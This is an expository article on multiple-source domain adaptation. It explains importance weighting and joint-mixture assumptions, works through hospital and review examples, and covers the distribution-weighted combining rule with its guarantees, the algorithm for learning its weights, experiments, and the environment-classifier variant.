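# Adapting predictions to an unlabelled population by reweighting models from several training environments

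## Predicting outcomes in a population without labels

Multiple-source domain adaptation is the task of predicting outcomes in a population where nobody has yet recorded them, using data or models from several other populations. A new intensive-care unit, for instance, has the age, sex and test results of its first patients but doesn't yet know which of them will survive. Other hospitals have years of records that include outcomes, and some have built risk models from them. If the new patients look like a blend of the patients at two of these hospitals, it seems reasonable to blend the two hospitals' models as well. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have proposed many ways to choose the blend, which differ mainly in what they assume similarities between patients imply about outcomes.

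There are K training populations, or environments (also called sources or domains), such as hospitals, states, studies or kinds of text. Environment k has its own distribution P_k(x, y) over covariates X, the input features, and outcomes Y. For each environment, the analyst has labelled data, meaning covariates paired with outcomes, or at least a predictor f_k fitted only to that environment's data. The test population, often called the target, has a distribution P_T(x, y), but the analyst sees only its covariates. The aim is to estimate P_T(y | x), the probability of each outcome for a case with covariates x.

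Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, illustrate the simplest version of the problem, with one training environment, using the age and cholesterol level of heart-disease patients from Budapest and from Long Beach, California. The Long Beach patients are older on average, and a straight decision boundary fitted to the Budapest patients fits them poorly. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats a similar case from eICU, a database of intensive-care stays, where the task is to estimate how well a model from one hospital would perform at three others. Kouw and Loog also raise, but do not pursue, the question of whether each of several training environments should be weighted according to its similarity to the test population.

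### What can change between populations

Any joint distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x), and either factor can change from one population to the next. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs. Conditional shift, which many papers call concept shift, is a change in P(y | x), the distribution of outcomes for a given input. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) illustrate covariate shift with a model trained on younger patients and then applied to older ones. They illustrate conditional shift with a revised treatment protocol, which changes outcomes for patients with the same features. The two shifts often occur together, which Butler and colleagues consider the usual case in healthcare.

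Conditional shift often comes from factors missing from the records. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied patients at six hospitals after surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. They name differences in standards of care and in unrecorded factors such as genetic alterations as likely causes. Predicted risks were less accurate when the cohorts were less alike, but they measured similarity using covariates and outcomes together, which is impossible for an unlabelled population. Differences in measurement can also cause conditional shift. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there give different readings for the same patient. Recalibrating the measurements would help, but reweighting the training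 patients would not, because a given reading corresponds to a different risk at the second hospital.

The shared-conditional assumption is that P(y | x) is the same in every environment and in the test population, and only the covariates shift. Kouw and Loog point to sample selection as a setting where it holds. If two data sets come from the same population, and selection into them depended only on the recorded covariates, people with the same covariates have the same risk in both. Elsewhere, nobody can verify the assumption without test labels, and it often fails, as Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) found in *Beyond Reweighting* across 680 replication studies in the social sciences.

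Overlap is the condition that inputs found in the test population also occur in the training environments. Data from a hospital that never admits children provide no direct evidence about children. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) expresses overlap as absolute continuity, which means that any event with probability zero in training also has probability zero in the test population. Tasche calls this a rather strong assumption. Given overlap and a shared conditional distribution of outcomes given inputs, an analyst can predict consistently for the new population by reweighting the old data. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) applies this approach to students' outcomes.

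### Importance weighting of individual samples

The standard remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which goes back to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Take a single environment k and a loss ℓ(f(x), y), such as the squared error of a prediction. The analyst wants a small expected loss in the test population but has labelled samples only from P_k. The density ratio r_k(x) = P_T(x) / P_k(x) connects the two:

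E_T[ℓ(f(X), Y)] = E_k[r_k(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)]

This holds because the left side equals an average over P_k with each sample weighted by P_T(x, y) / P_k(x, y). That weight depends on the unseen outcomes, but under the shared-conditional assumption P_T(y | x) and P_k(y | x) are equal and cancel, leaving the ratio of covariate densities r_k(x), which can be estimated from unlabelled data. One can estimate the two densities separately and divide, or train a classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs and convert its probabilities into the ratio. The analyst then fits the model as usual, with each training sample weighted by r_k(x).

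Suppose that 20 per cent of the patients at a training hospital are older, compared with half of those at the test hospital. Each older patient gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and each younger one 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, so one older patient counts as much as four younger ones. These uneven weights make estimates noisier. By the usual approximation, the effective sample size is the actual size divided by the average of the squared weights, which is 1.56 here, so 1,000 weighted patients give about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones. If only 1 per cent of the training patients were older, each would get a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would fall to about 40.

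With continuous covariates, the density ratio may have no upper limit. For example, the ratio of two normal densities with the same variance but different means grows exponentially in one direction. Kouw and Loog report that an importance-weighted classifier converges only if the expected squared weight is finite. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the ratio is bounded, or that it is unbounded but known exactly.

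Shimodaira also worked out when weighting helps. If the model is misspecified, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relation, the density ratio is the best weight in large samples because it makes the line fit well where the test inputs lie. If the model can represent the true relation, unweighted fitting is best, since samples from any region help to estimate the same curve and weights only add variance. In moderate samples, the best weight lies between these two. A common compromise is to raise the ratio to a power between 0 and 1, as *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) averages models that use different powers, and its averaging weights concentrate near the unweighted fit when the linear model is correct. The method covers one training population, and the paper leaves the case of several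 populations with unequal relevance to future work.

### Weighting whole environments

With several environments, an analyst can put weights on whole environments instead of on individual samples. A population-level weight is one number per environment, the same for every input from the test population:

f(x) = Σ_k β_k f_k(x)

where the weights β_k are non-negative and add up to 1. An input-level weight w_k(x) takes the place of β_k and changes with the input, so that one hospital's model may dominate for younger patients and another's for older ones. Weights can also go on the training losses. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, minimise a sum of the environments' average losses, each multiplied by its β_k, and so obtain a single new model. That requires the labelled data from every environment. Mansour, Mohri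 and Rostamizadeh, in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, combine finished predictors instead, partly because in large-vocabulary speech recognition the recordings behind a model are often no longer available.

There is one assumption under which the right weights follow by simple algebra. Suppose that the test population is a joint mixture of the environments, in X and Y together:

P_T(x, y) = Σ_k λ_k P_k(x, y)

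The mixture proportions λ_k are non-negative and add up to 1. For hospitals this means that a share λ_k of the test patients is statistically just like the patients of hospital k, outcomes included. Summing over the outcomes gives P_T(x) = Σ_k λ_k P_k(x). Now write each joint distribution as P_k(x) P_k(y | x) and divide both sides by P_T(x):

P_T(y | x) = Σ_k [λ_k P_k(x) / P_T(x)] P_k(y | x)

The expression in square brackets is an input-level weight, which by Bayes' rule is the probability that a test case with input x came from environment k. *Mixture Domain Adaptation to Improve Semantic Segmentation in Real-World Surveillance* (Piérard, Cioppa and colleagues, 2022) derives the identity for labelling the pixels of camera images. Mansour and colleagues had already proposed the same weights, with an error guarantee for predictors that are only approximately right.

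The derivation does not require the outcome's conditional distribution given the inputs to be the same in every environment. The same kind of patient may face quite different risks at two hospitals, and the weighted average is still exactly right if each predictor is right for its own environment and the proportions are known. Overlap does not have to be assumed separately, because any input found in a mixture is found in at least one of its components.

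The bracket also equals λ_k / r_k(x), the mixture proportion divided by the density ratio, which relates the combining rule to importance weighting. Where environment k has few samples relative to the test population, importance weighting gives those samples large weights, while the combining rule gives environment k's predictor a small weight and relies on the other predictors. The rule's weights always lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot become very large at rare inputs.

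Under the joint mixture, the expected loss in the test population is Σ_k λ_k E_k[ℓ(f(X), Y)], so each training population's loss is weighted by its λ_k. A sufficiently flexible model that minimises this sum gives the same P_T(y | x) as averaging the predictors with weights that depend on the input. Averaging the trained predictors with the fixed weights λ_k does not give this result, because each predictor then has the same weight on inputs that were rare in its training data as on inputs that were common.

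The choice matters more when the predictors disagree more. Piérard and colleagues point out that, under a joint mixture, the test population's probabilities always lie within the range of the environments' probabilities, and if every environment has the same most likely class for an input, so does the mixture.

The proportions λ_k are usually unknown. Using only the covariates, an analyst can look for values that make the mixture of training covariate distributions match P_T(x), but there may be more than one solution. For example, with three hospitals and a single two-valued covariate, many mixtures fit equally well. Even a perfect and unique fit establishes only that the covariates mix in those proportions, and without labels from the target population, the analyst can't check whether the outcomes mix in the same way.

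### An example with two hospitals

Suppose age group is the only covariate. Older patients make up 20 per cent of hospital A, 80 per cent of hospital B and 50 per cent of the test hospital. Only an equal mix of A and B matches the age distribution at the test hospital, so both mixture proportions are 0.5. A's model predicts a risk of 0.10 for younger patients and 0.40 for older ones. B's model predicts 0.30 and 0.60.

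Equal population-level weights give predictions of 0.20 for younger patients and 0.50 for older ones. For a younger patient, the input-level rule gives A's model a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8 and B's model the remaining 0.2. These weights are reversed for an older patient. The predictions are therefore 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14 for younger patients and 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.56 for older ones.

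Suppose the true risks in the two age groups at the test hospital are 0.10 and 0.60. Each model then predicts the correct risk for the age group that dominated its training data and is off by 0.20 for the other, as one might expect of models with little data on part of the population. With equal weights, the predictions are off by 0.10 in both groups, a mean squared error of 0.01 against the true risks, and no other population-level weights do better. With the input-level rule, they are off by 0.04 in both groups, a mean squared error of 0.0016.

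If both models and all the patients' ages stay the same, but the unseen outcomes in the test hospital now follow the risks that A's model predicts, 0.10 and 0.40, the analyst still computes the same weights and the same predictions, 0.14 and 0.56. The prediction for older patients is now off by 0.16, and the mean squared error rises to 0.0136. A's model alone would have made no error, and even equal weights would have done better than the input-level rule. The table also includes a test hospital that is an equal joint mixture of A and B.

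| True risks at the test hospital (younger, older) | Equal population-level weights | Input-level weights | A's model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.60 | 0.0100 | 0.0016 | 0.0200 |
| 0.14, 0.56 (joint mixture) | 0.0036 | 0 | 0.0136 |
| 0.10, 0.40 | 0.0100 | 0.0136 | 0 |

Using the ages more cleverly would not have helped, because any method that works from only the two models and the ages must give older patients the same prediction whether their true risk is 0.60 or 0.40. Predicting 0.50 for older patients and 0.10 for younger ones keeps the worst-case error as small as possible, with a mean squared error of 0.005 in either case.

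### Assumptions that link covariates to outcomes

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an analyst can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the test population only if some assumption about the shift singles out one P_T(y | x). This holds even if the analyst knows the labelled training distribution and the distribution of the test covariates perfectly.

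In their illustration, two classes each produce a bell-shaped distribution of a single measurement. The classes are equally common in training, but in the test population the two bells appear in proportions of 80 to 20. This could be label shift, in which the classes themselves are now 80 to 20 but each still produces the same measurements, as when a disease is more common at one hospital but looks the same everywhere. It could also be covariate shift, in which P(y | x) stays the same and only the distribution of measurements changes. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, but for a measurement midway between the bells, the probability of the more common class is 0.8 under label shift and 0.5 under covariate shift. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) had already shown that reweighting can greatly improve predictions on one task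 and dramatically worsen them on another, even when the two tasks have indistinguishable training data.

With several labelled environments, unlike with only one, an analyst can compare conditional distributions across environments, or hide the outcomes of one environment and try to predict them from the others. The result applies to the test population only if that population is related to the environments as they are related to each other, which also has to be assumed.

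The assumptions differ in how much they let the outcomes vary. Under the shared-conditional assumption, the same covariates imply the same risk in every environment, so similarity in covariates matters only because each model is more accurate where its training data were dense. The joint mixture assumption lets risks differ between environments but requires the outcomes to mix in the same proportions as the covariates. Label shift keeps P(x | y) fixed and lets only the frequency of the outcomes change. Tasche studies factorizable joint shift, which combines label shift with covariate shift, and notes that the test covariates do not determine this shift uniquely without further constraints.

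Other assumptions concern how the populations arose. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) assumes that the environments and the test population are drawn independently from a common distribution over populations, and that P(x) carries information about the prediction task, so a learner can use many environments to learn how the task relates to P(x). In the random shift model of Jeong and Rothenhäusler, each environment differs from the test population by many small random changes to the joint distribution of X and Y. If an environment's covariates are distributed similarly to the test population's, that is then evidence that its outcomes are too. A more cautious analyst may assume only that the test population's conditional distribution of Y given X is a mixture of the environments' conditionals, in unknown proportions, and choose the predictor with the smallest worst-case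 error over the possible mixtures.

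## Weighting predictors by the density of the input

Mansour and colleagues gave the first theoretical analysis of this problem in 2008. They considered an analyst who has trained predictors but may no longer have the training data. They applied their analysis to Amazon product reviews, where a model uses the text of a review to predict the customer's rating from 1 to 5. An analyst may have separate models for books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, and then receive reviews that mix these categories in unknown proportions.

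In their setting, environment k has a covariate distribution D_k(x), written P_k(x) above, which the analyst knows or estimates from unlabelled inputs. It also has a predictor h_k whose expected loss in that environment is at most ε. The test population's covariate distribution is a mixture of these, D_λ(x) = Σ_k λ_k D_k(x). The outcome is a deterministic function f of the input, and f is the same in every environment and in the test population. This is the strictest form of the shared-conditional assumption.

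### Why fixed averages fail

Suppose there are only two possible inputs, a and b, with correct outcomes f(a) = 1 and f(b) = 0. Environment A contains only a, and environment B contains only b. A's predictor always outputs 1 and B's always outputs 0, so each makes no errors in its own environment and ε = 0.

Suppose the test population is half a and half b. A fixed average with weight z on A's predictor outputs z for both inputs. It is off by 1 − z on a and by z on b, so its mean absolute error is (1 − z)/2 + z/2 = 1/2 for any z. Knowing that the population is evenly split doesn't help, because no single number is close to both outcomes.

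Other losses lead to the same difficulty. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, show that the squared error of any fixed average in this example is at least 1/4. They also extend the example to K environments and to cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the true outcome. Any fixed average then has a loss of at least log K on some mixture, the same loss as assigning equal probability to each of K outcomes.

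### The distribution-weighted rule

Mansour and colleagues' remedy is to weight each predictor by how common the input is in that predictor's environment:

h_z(x) = Σ_k z_k D_k(x) h_k(x) / Σ_j z_j D_j(x)

The numbers z_k are non-negative and add up to 1. In the two-point example, b never occurs in A, so B's predictor gets all the weight at b, and A's predictor gets all the weight at a. Any z with both entries positive gives a loss of zero. With z = λ, the weights are the input-level weights that Bayes' rule gave for a joint mixture.

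If the analyst knows λ and sets z = λ, the loss in the test population is at most ε. The proof needs a loss ℓ that is convex in the prediction, which means that the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. Absolute and squared error both qualify. Then

Σ_x D_λ(x) ℓ(h_λ(x), f(x))
≤ Σ_x D_λ(x) Σ_k [λ_k D_k(x) / D_λ(x)] ℓ(h_k(x), f(x))
= Σ_k λ_k Σ_x D_k(x) ℓ(h_k(x), f(x))
= Σ_k λ_k ε_k ≤ ε

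where ε_k is the loss of predictor k in its own environment. The inequality in the second line is convexity. In the third line D_λ(x) cancels, so each predictor's mistakes count only as often as they occur at home, where they are small on average. This step relies on the common function f. If the outcomes in the test population followed a different function, the small losses ε_k would no longer be the relevant ones.

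### One set of weights for every mixture

An analyst who doesn't know λ could set all the z_k equal. Mansour and colleagues prove that the loss is then at most Kε for any mixture, and that it is of that order in some cases. With two environments it can reach 2ε − ε², almost twice the loss of the original predictors.

They also prove that, for any given f, there is a better choice, a single z for which the loss is at most ε, up to an arbitrarily small excess, in every mixture of the environments.

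In an invented example, reviews are either long or short. Long reviews make up 90 per cent of the book reviews and 40 per cent of the kitchen reviews. The book model is exact on long reviews and off by one star on short ones. The kitchen model is off by a quarter of a star on long reviews and exact on short ones. Each model therefore has a mean absolute error of 0.10 in its own category.

| Predictor | Error on book reviews | Error on kitchen reviews |
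|---|---|---|
| Book model alone | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| Kitchen model alone | 0.225 | 0.100 |
| Best fixed average (0.2 on the book model) | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Distribution-weighted, z = (0.5, 0.5) | 0.084 | 0.116 |
| Distribution-weighted, z = (0.4, 0.6) | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The error in a mixture is the average of the two errors in a row, weighted by λ, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the category with the larger error. With equal z, that is the kitchen category, whose error of 0.116 exceeds ε. Moving some weight to the kitchen model makes both errors 0.10, so the proportions in the test population no longer affect the overall error.

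The general proof has the same two parts. One part shows that some z makes the losses equal. Mansour and colleagues define a map that takes any z to a new one, in which environments with above-average loss have more weight:

new z_k = (z_k L_k + η′/K) / (Σ_j z_j L_j + η′)

Here L_k is the loss of the combined predictor in environment k, and η′ is a small positive constant. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from the set of possible weights to itself leaves at least one choice of weights unchanged. With those weights, no environment's loss can exceed the weighted average γ = Σ_j z_j L_j by more than η′, since otherwise the map would increase that environment's weight. Adding a small multiple η of the uniform distribution to the densities makes the map continuous by preventing division by zero where no environment has any data.

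The other part shows that the common loss is small. The average γ is the loss of h_z in the mixture with proportions z. By the convexity argument above with λ = z, this loss is at most ε plus a small term due to the smoothing. For fixed averages, some z also equalises the losses, but the common loss need not be small. It is 0.20 in the review example and 1/2 in the two-point example.

This argument uses only quantities from the training environments, so the analyst can choose z before seeing any cases from the test population, and afterwards needs only the densities at each new input. The drawback is that ε is the loss of the worst predictor. Suppose two predictors have losses of 0.02 and 0.20 in their own training environments, and 90 per cent of the test population comes from the better predictor's environment. An analyst who knew λ could guarantee a loss of at most 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20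 = 0.038, whereas the z chosen without knowing λ guarantees only 0.20.

The good z also depends on f, which the analyst knows only through labelled data or the predictors. Mansour and colleagues prove a weaker bound of 3ε for a z that must work for every function f on which the predictors have losses of at most ε. The loss must obey the triangle inequality, as absolute error does. Any two such functions are each within ε of the combined predictor h_λ on any mixture, so they are within 2ε of each other, and this 2ε adds to the original ε.

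### Test populations outside the mixtures

A new population is rarely an exact mixture of old ones. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, a paper they first presented in 2009, extend the guarantee to any test population P(x), at a cost that grows with its distance from the nearest mixture. They measure distance with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

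D_α(P‖Q) = [1/(α − 1)] log Σ_x P(x) [P(x)/Q(x)]^(α−1)

The divergence is zero only if P and Q are the same, and a higher α puts more emphasis on inputs that are much more common under P than under Q. The bound uses the exponential of the divergence, d_α(P‖Q), which equals 1 for identical distributions. For α = 2, this is the average squared importance weight, which is 1.56 for the earlier pair of hospitals, where 20 and 50 per cent of patients are older. As α grows, d_α approaches the largest importance weight, which is 2.5 for the same pair.

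Let d_α(P‖𝒬) be the smallest value of d_α between P and any mixture of the environments, and let M be the largest possible loss on a single case. For the λ of that nearest mixture, Mansour and colleagues prove that

loss of h_λ in P ≤ [d_α(P‖𝒬) ε]^((α−1)/α) M^(1/α)

The factor ε is the loss that the rule guarantees in the nearest mixture. The factor d_α allows for the possibility that inputs on which the combined predictor errs are more common in P than in the mixture. The exponent and M come from Hölder's inequality, which converts an average over the mixture into an average over P. With ε = 0.01, M = 1 and the divergences of the two hospitals, α = 2 gives a bound of √(1.56 × 0.01) ≈ 0.125. As α grows without limit, the exponent approaches 1 and M drops out, so the bound approaches 2.5 × 0.01 = 0.025. A high α is therefore better when no input is vastly more common in P than in the mixture,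 while a low α is better when a few rare inputs are vastly more common in P.

If P is itself a mixture, d_α is 1 for every α and the bound is ε. If P contains inputs that no environment contains, d_α is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The same bound, with a small addition to ε, holds for the all-purpose z, so the analyst can use this z without knowing P. Mansour and colleagues show that the bound is not unduly pessimistic by constructing test populations with a larger share of the inputs on which the predictor errs. The loss on these populations nearly reaches the bound.

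Each environment can also have its own labelling function f_k. If every f_k is within δ of the correct function on the test population, the bound for a known P increases by Kδ. This increase is modest when δ is small, but δ depends on the test population's outcomes, which nobody has observed.

### Environments with different conditionals

Hoffman and colleagues allow random outcomes, with a possibly different P_k(y | x) in each environment. For squared error, and for a test population whose covariates are a mixture, they replace ε in the guarantee with

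ε_T = max_k [E_k d_α(P_T(·|x)‖P_k(·|x))^(α−1)]^(1/α) ε^((α−1)/α) M^(1/α)

where E_k averages over the inputs of environment k. The new divergence compares outcomes for the same input. Suppose that the risk of some event is 0.25 for every input in environment k and 0.5 in the test population. No outcome is then more than twice as probable in the test population as in environment k, and for large α this environment's term in the formula approaches 2ε. If all the conditionals agree, ε_T falls back to ε. Because of the maximum over k, one environment with very different outcomes is enough to spoil the guarantee.

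For predictors that output a probability for each outcome, Hoffman and colleagues define a second rule that replaces D_k(x) with the joint density D_k(x, y). Its loss is at most ε, up to a small excess, on every joint mixture, even if the conditionals differ. However, the rule's outputs need not add up to 1, so this bound does not entirely remove the problem of conditional shift. For example, suppose K environments share a single input, and each has a different certain outcome. For each outcome, only one environment has positive density, and its predictor outputs 1. The rule therefore gives all K outcomes a "probability" of 1 and has a cross-entropy of zero on any mixture.

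Dividing by the sum turns these outputs into probabilities of 1/K each, and the loss becomes log K, which is no better than that of a fixed average. Hoffman and colleagues prove that the normalised rule keeps the guarantee of ε if the conditionals are the same and every environment gives at least some minimum probability to every pair of input and outcome. Where the conditionals differ, they recommend weights based on D_k(x) alone. These weights produce proper probabilities, but the guarantee is again the bound with ε_T. Using one z for every mixture is therefore safe only when the environments roughly agree on outcomes. When they disagree, the joint mixture identity still gives the right answer, but using it requires knowing λ.

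### Finding the weights

The 2008 proof shows that a good z exists but not how to find it. In *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*, Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017) explain why computing the fixed point directly is impractical. For any general method that relies on evaluating the map, the number of evaluations needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of environments and the digits of accuracy. Applying the map repeatedly may work, but only if the starting point happens to be close enough to the solution.

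They therefore recast the search as an optimisation problem. The analyst looks for the z that minimises γ, where for every environment k

L(D_k, h_z) − L(D_z, h_z) ≤ γ

and L(D, h) is the expected loss of h in population D. (From here on, γ is an excess over the average loss.) Since L(D_z, h_z) is a weighted average of the environments' losses, the largest of them cannot fall below it, so γ cannot be negative. The fixed-point argument shows that γ can be as close to zero as one likes. The analyst therefore knows the value of the optimum in advance and can tell whether a search has found it.

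The constraints are not convex in z, so ordinary convex optimisation doesn't apply. Hoffman and colleagues show that, for squared error and for cross-entropy, each left-hand side is a difference of two convex functions, u_k(z) − v_k(z). For squared error they obtain this form by adding −2M log K_z(x) to the error at each input and subtracting it again, where K_z(x) is the denominator of the smoothed rule. The added term is curved enough to make the sum convex. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

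1. Start from some z_0, such as equal weights.
2. At the current z_t, replace each v_k by its tangent there, v_k(z_t) + (z − z_t)·∇v_k(z_t). A convex function lies on or above its tangent, so the new constraint is at least as strict as the original.
3. Minimise γ under the new constraints. This is a convex problem, because u_k is convex and the tangent is linear. The solution is z_{t+1}.
4. Repeat until z stops changing. The value of γ never rises, because z_t itself satisfies the new constraints with the old γ.
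5. Check whether γ is close to zero. If it isn't, start again from a different z_0.

The procedure is guaranteed to converge only to a stationary point, which may not be the best solution. Hoffman and colleagues tried it on synthetic data with known densities. In one test, each of two environments was an even mixture of three out of four two-dimensional Gaussians, the outcome was x_1² + x_2², and the predictors were linear. Another test used three environments with three classes each. In both tests, γ approached zero from every starting point they tried.

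### Experiments on reviews and images

The 2008 experiments used 2,000 reviews from each of the four Amazon categories. For each category, Mansour and colleagues trained a support vector regression model and estimated D_k with a unigram language model, which treats the words in a text as independent. They gave the rule the true mixture proportions by setting z = λ. The rule had a lower error than fixed averages on an even mixture of all four categories and on mixtures of two.

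In the follow-up, Mansour and colleagues tested populations outside the mixtures. They built two synthetic environments from four Gaussians centred on the corners of a square. Each environment contained three of the Gaussians, two of which were common to both, so no mixture of the environments could reproduce a test population with equal shares of all four. The outcome was the sign of x_1x_2, which no linear classifier can represent, and each base classifier misclassified every point in at least one quadrant. As they varied the mixture parameter, the combined predictor's error followed a curve with the same shape as the Rényi divergence. On the Amazon data, they combined models for two categories and tested the combination on an even mixture of the other two. It did significantly better than either model, although the theory guarantees little in such a case.

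Hoffman and colleagues were the first to test a learned z. For the reviews, they used bigram language models, which consider pairs of adjacent words, and ten random splits, each with 1,600 training and 400 test reviews per category. To find z without real labels, they drew 10,000 sentences from each language model and labelled them with the predictors' outputs. One baseline was kernel mean matching, which weights training samples so that their average features match those of the unlabelled test inputs, then trains a new model.

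For images, they used convolutional networks on two tasks. One was to recognise digits in photographed house numbers (SVHN) and two sets of scanned handwriting (MNIST and USPS). The other was to recognise 31 kinds of office object in pictures from Amazon, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. The table gives results on test sets that pool all of a task's environments.

| Predictor | Reviews (mean squared error) | Digits (accuracy, %) | Office objects (accuracy, %) |
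|---|---|---|---|
| Best model from one environment | 1.91 | 84.2 | 69.9 |
| Equal fixed average | 1.74 | 80.7 | 75.9 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.82 | – | – |
| One model trained on all the data | – | 93.3 | 79.3 |
| Distribution-weighted, learned z | 1.61 | 93.6 | 80.2 |

The distribution-weighted rule matched or slightly exceeded a network trained on all the data, without retraining. On digits, the fixed average did worse than the SVHN model alone. On test sets from a single environment, the rule performed about as well as that environment's own model. Its error on kitchen reviews was 1.45, compared with 1.46 for the kitchen model, and its accuracy on USPS digits was 95.6 per cent, compared with 96.6 per cent for the USPS model.

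The comparison with kernel mean matching is less informative than it looks because the two methods had different amounts of training data. Hoffman and colleagues trained kernel mean matching on 1,600 reviews in all, 400 from each category, while each of the four models behind the distribution-weighted rule was trained on 1,600. Kernel mean matching did have the advantage of using test inputs.

The test populations also suited the method. The experimenters pooled held-out cases from the training environments, so the joint mixture assumption held by construction, and labels such as "7" or "desk lamp" mean the same thing in every collection. The digit collections are also easy to tell apart, because one consists of colour photographs and the others of greyscale scans. Choosing the right network for each image may have accounted for most of the gain. The webcam and SLR pictures are more alike,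 but choosing the wrong network for them does little harm, because the webcam network recognised 91.7 per cent of the SLR pictures and the SLR network 89.6 per cent of the webcam pictures.

### Densities in high dimensions

All these results depend on estimates of D_k(x), which are hard to obtain when x has hundreds or thousands of features. The rule uses only the ratios between the environments' densities, but errors in a ratio build up across features. Suppose an input is equally common in two environments and the features are independent. If the estimated log-density for one environment is too high by 0.01 per feature, the total error over 1,000 features is 10. The estimated ratio is then e^10, or about 22,000, and one predictor gets virtually all the weight, although each should get half.

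The rule then reduces to using only the predictor from the environment with the highest estimated density. Even with the true densities, the guarantee Mansour and colleagues prove for this simpler rule on mixtures is Kε.

Their bound for estimated densities deteriorates in the same way. It multiplies ε by d_α between the estimated and the true distribution, and when the features are independent, this d_α is the product of the values for each feature. With 1,000 features, a value of 1.01 per feature gives 1.01^1000, about 21,000, which makes the bound useless. Converting from true to estimated densities also requires applying Hölder's inequality a second time, so with α = 2 the bound for a known test population depends on the fourth root of ε. An ε of 0.01 becomes about 0.32 before it is multiplied by the divergences.

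Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that density estimation can be difficult in general, but argue that simple methods are enough here because the densities only indicate the relative importance of the environments. Their results support this for environments that look very different. For the image tasks, they estimated densities on features from each environment's own network, using kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian bump on each training example. Densities on the features of different networks have different scales. A learned z can correct a constant difference in scale, but not one that varies from image to image. The digit task provided 200 labelled images per environment for learning z. Later methods avoid the scale problem by training a classifier to tell the environments apart.

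Inputs far from the training data of every environment cause a further difficulty. The weights always add up to 1, and one tiny density may be thousands of times larger than the others, so a single predictor can still get a weight close to 1 on such an input. The smoothing term η helps only where all the densities fall well below it, and there the rule becomes an equal average. The weights do not make the prediction less confident in either case.

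### Weighting training and test inputs together

Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, deal with rare inputs by putting weights on the test inputs as well as on the training samples. Their method starts from one labelled training population and the shared-conditional assumption. They cap the training weight b(x), which in importance weighting is the full density ratio, at a constant C and make up the difference with a test weight a(x):

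b(x) = min(P_T(x)/P_k(x), C)
a(x) = min(C P_k(x)/P_T(x), 1)

These weights satisfy a(x) P_T(x) = b(x) P_k(x) for every x, so an average over the test population weighted by a(x) equals the same average over the training population weighted by b(x). Overlap is unnecessary because a(x) is zero for test inputs that never occur in training.

In the earlier example of a hospital where only 1 per cent of patients are older, importance weighting reduced 1,000 patients to an effective sample of about 40. With C = 5, older patients have a training weight of 5 and a test weight of 0.1, and the effective sample rises to about 600 by the same approximation.

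The drawback is lower confidence about older patients. Segovia-Martín and colleagues fit a classifier that minimises the worst-case loss over all joint distributions that have the test population's covariate distribution and roughly match the weighted feature averages from training. With the logarithmic loss, the test weight a(x) multiplies the scores from which the classifier computes its probabilities. At a test weight of 0.1, a prediction that would have been 0.90 between two classes becomes 0.55. A positive weight changes the classifier's confidence but not which class is most likely. At a weight of zero, all classes are equally probable. They generalise kernel mean matching to compute both sets of weights at once, which avoids estimating the two densities separately.

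*A Unified View of Double-Weighting for Marginal Distribution Shift* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2025) extends double-weighting to several environments and also covers label shift. Each environment has its own training and test weights. The method chooses all of them jointly, so how much it relies on one environment for a given input also depends on the other environments. The authors criticize existing methods for combining sources equally for all inputs, but the distribution-weighted rule doesn't do this. They prove that their method has a significantly larger effective sample size than existing methods, and they report better classification on synthetic and real data. Unlike the distribution-weighted rule, their method needs the training samples, so it can't be used when only the trained predictors are available.

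## Weighting predictors with an environment classifier

A classifier that tells the environments apart can supply the weights of the distribution-weighted rule without any density estimates. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2021), in *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, train a model to predict from x alone which environment an input came from. Its output Q(k | x), the estimated probability of environment k, takes the place of the density D_k(x):

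h_z(x) = Σ_k z_k Q(k | x) h_k(x) / Σ_j z_j Q(j | x)

Training this classifier requires covariates from every environment but no outcomes.

Bayes' rule shows why the two forms agree. If a share c_k of the classifier's training inputs comes from environment k, a perfect classifier outputs

Q(k | x) = c_k D_k(x) / Σ_j c_j D_j(x)

When all the shares are equal, they cancel. The remaining denominator, Σ_j D_j(x), is the same for every environment, so it cancels from the combining rule too. The predictions are therefore the same as those of the density-based rule, and the guarantee of a loss of at most ε on mixtures still holds.

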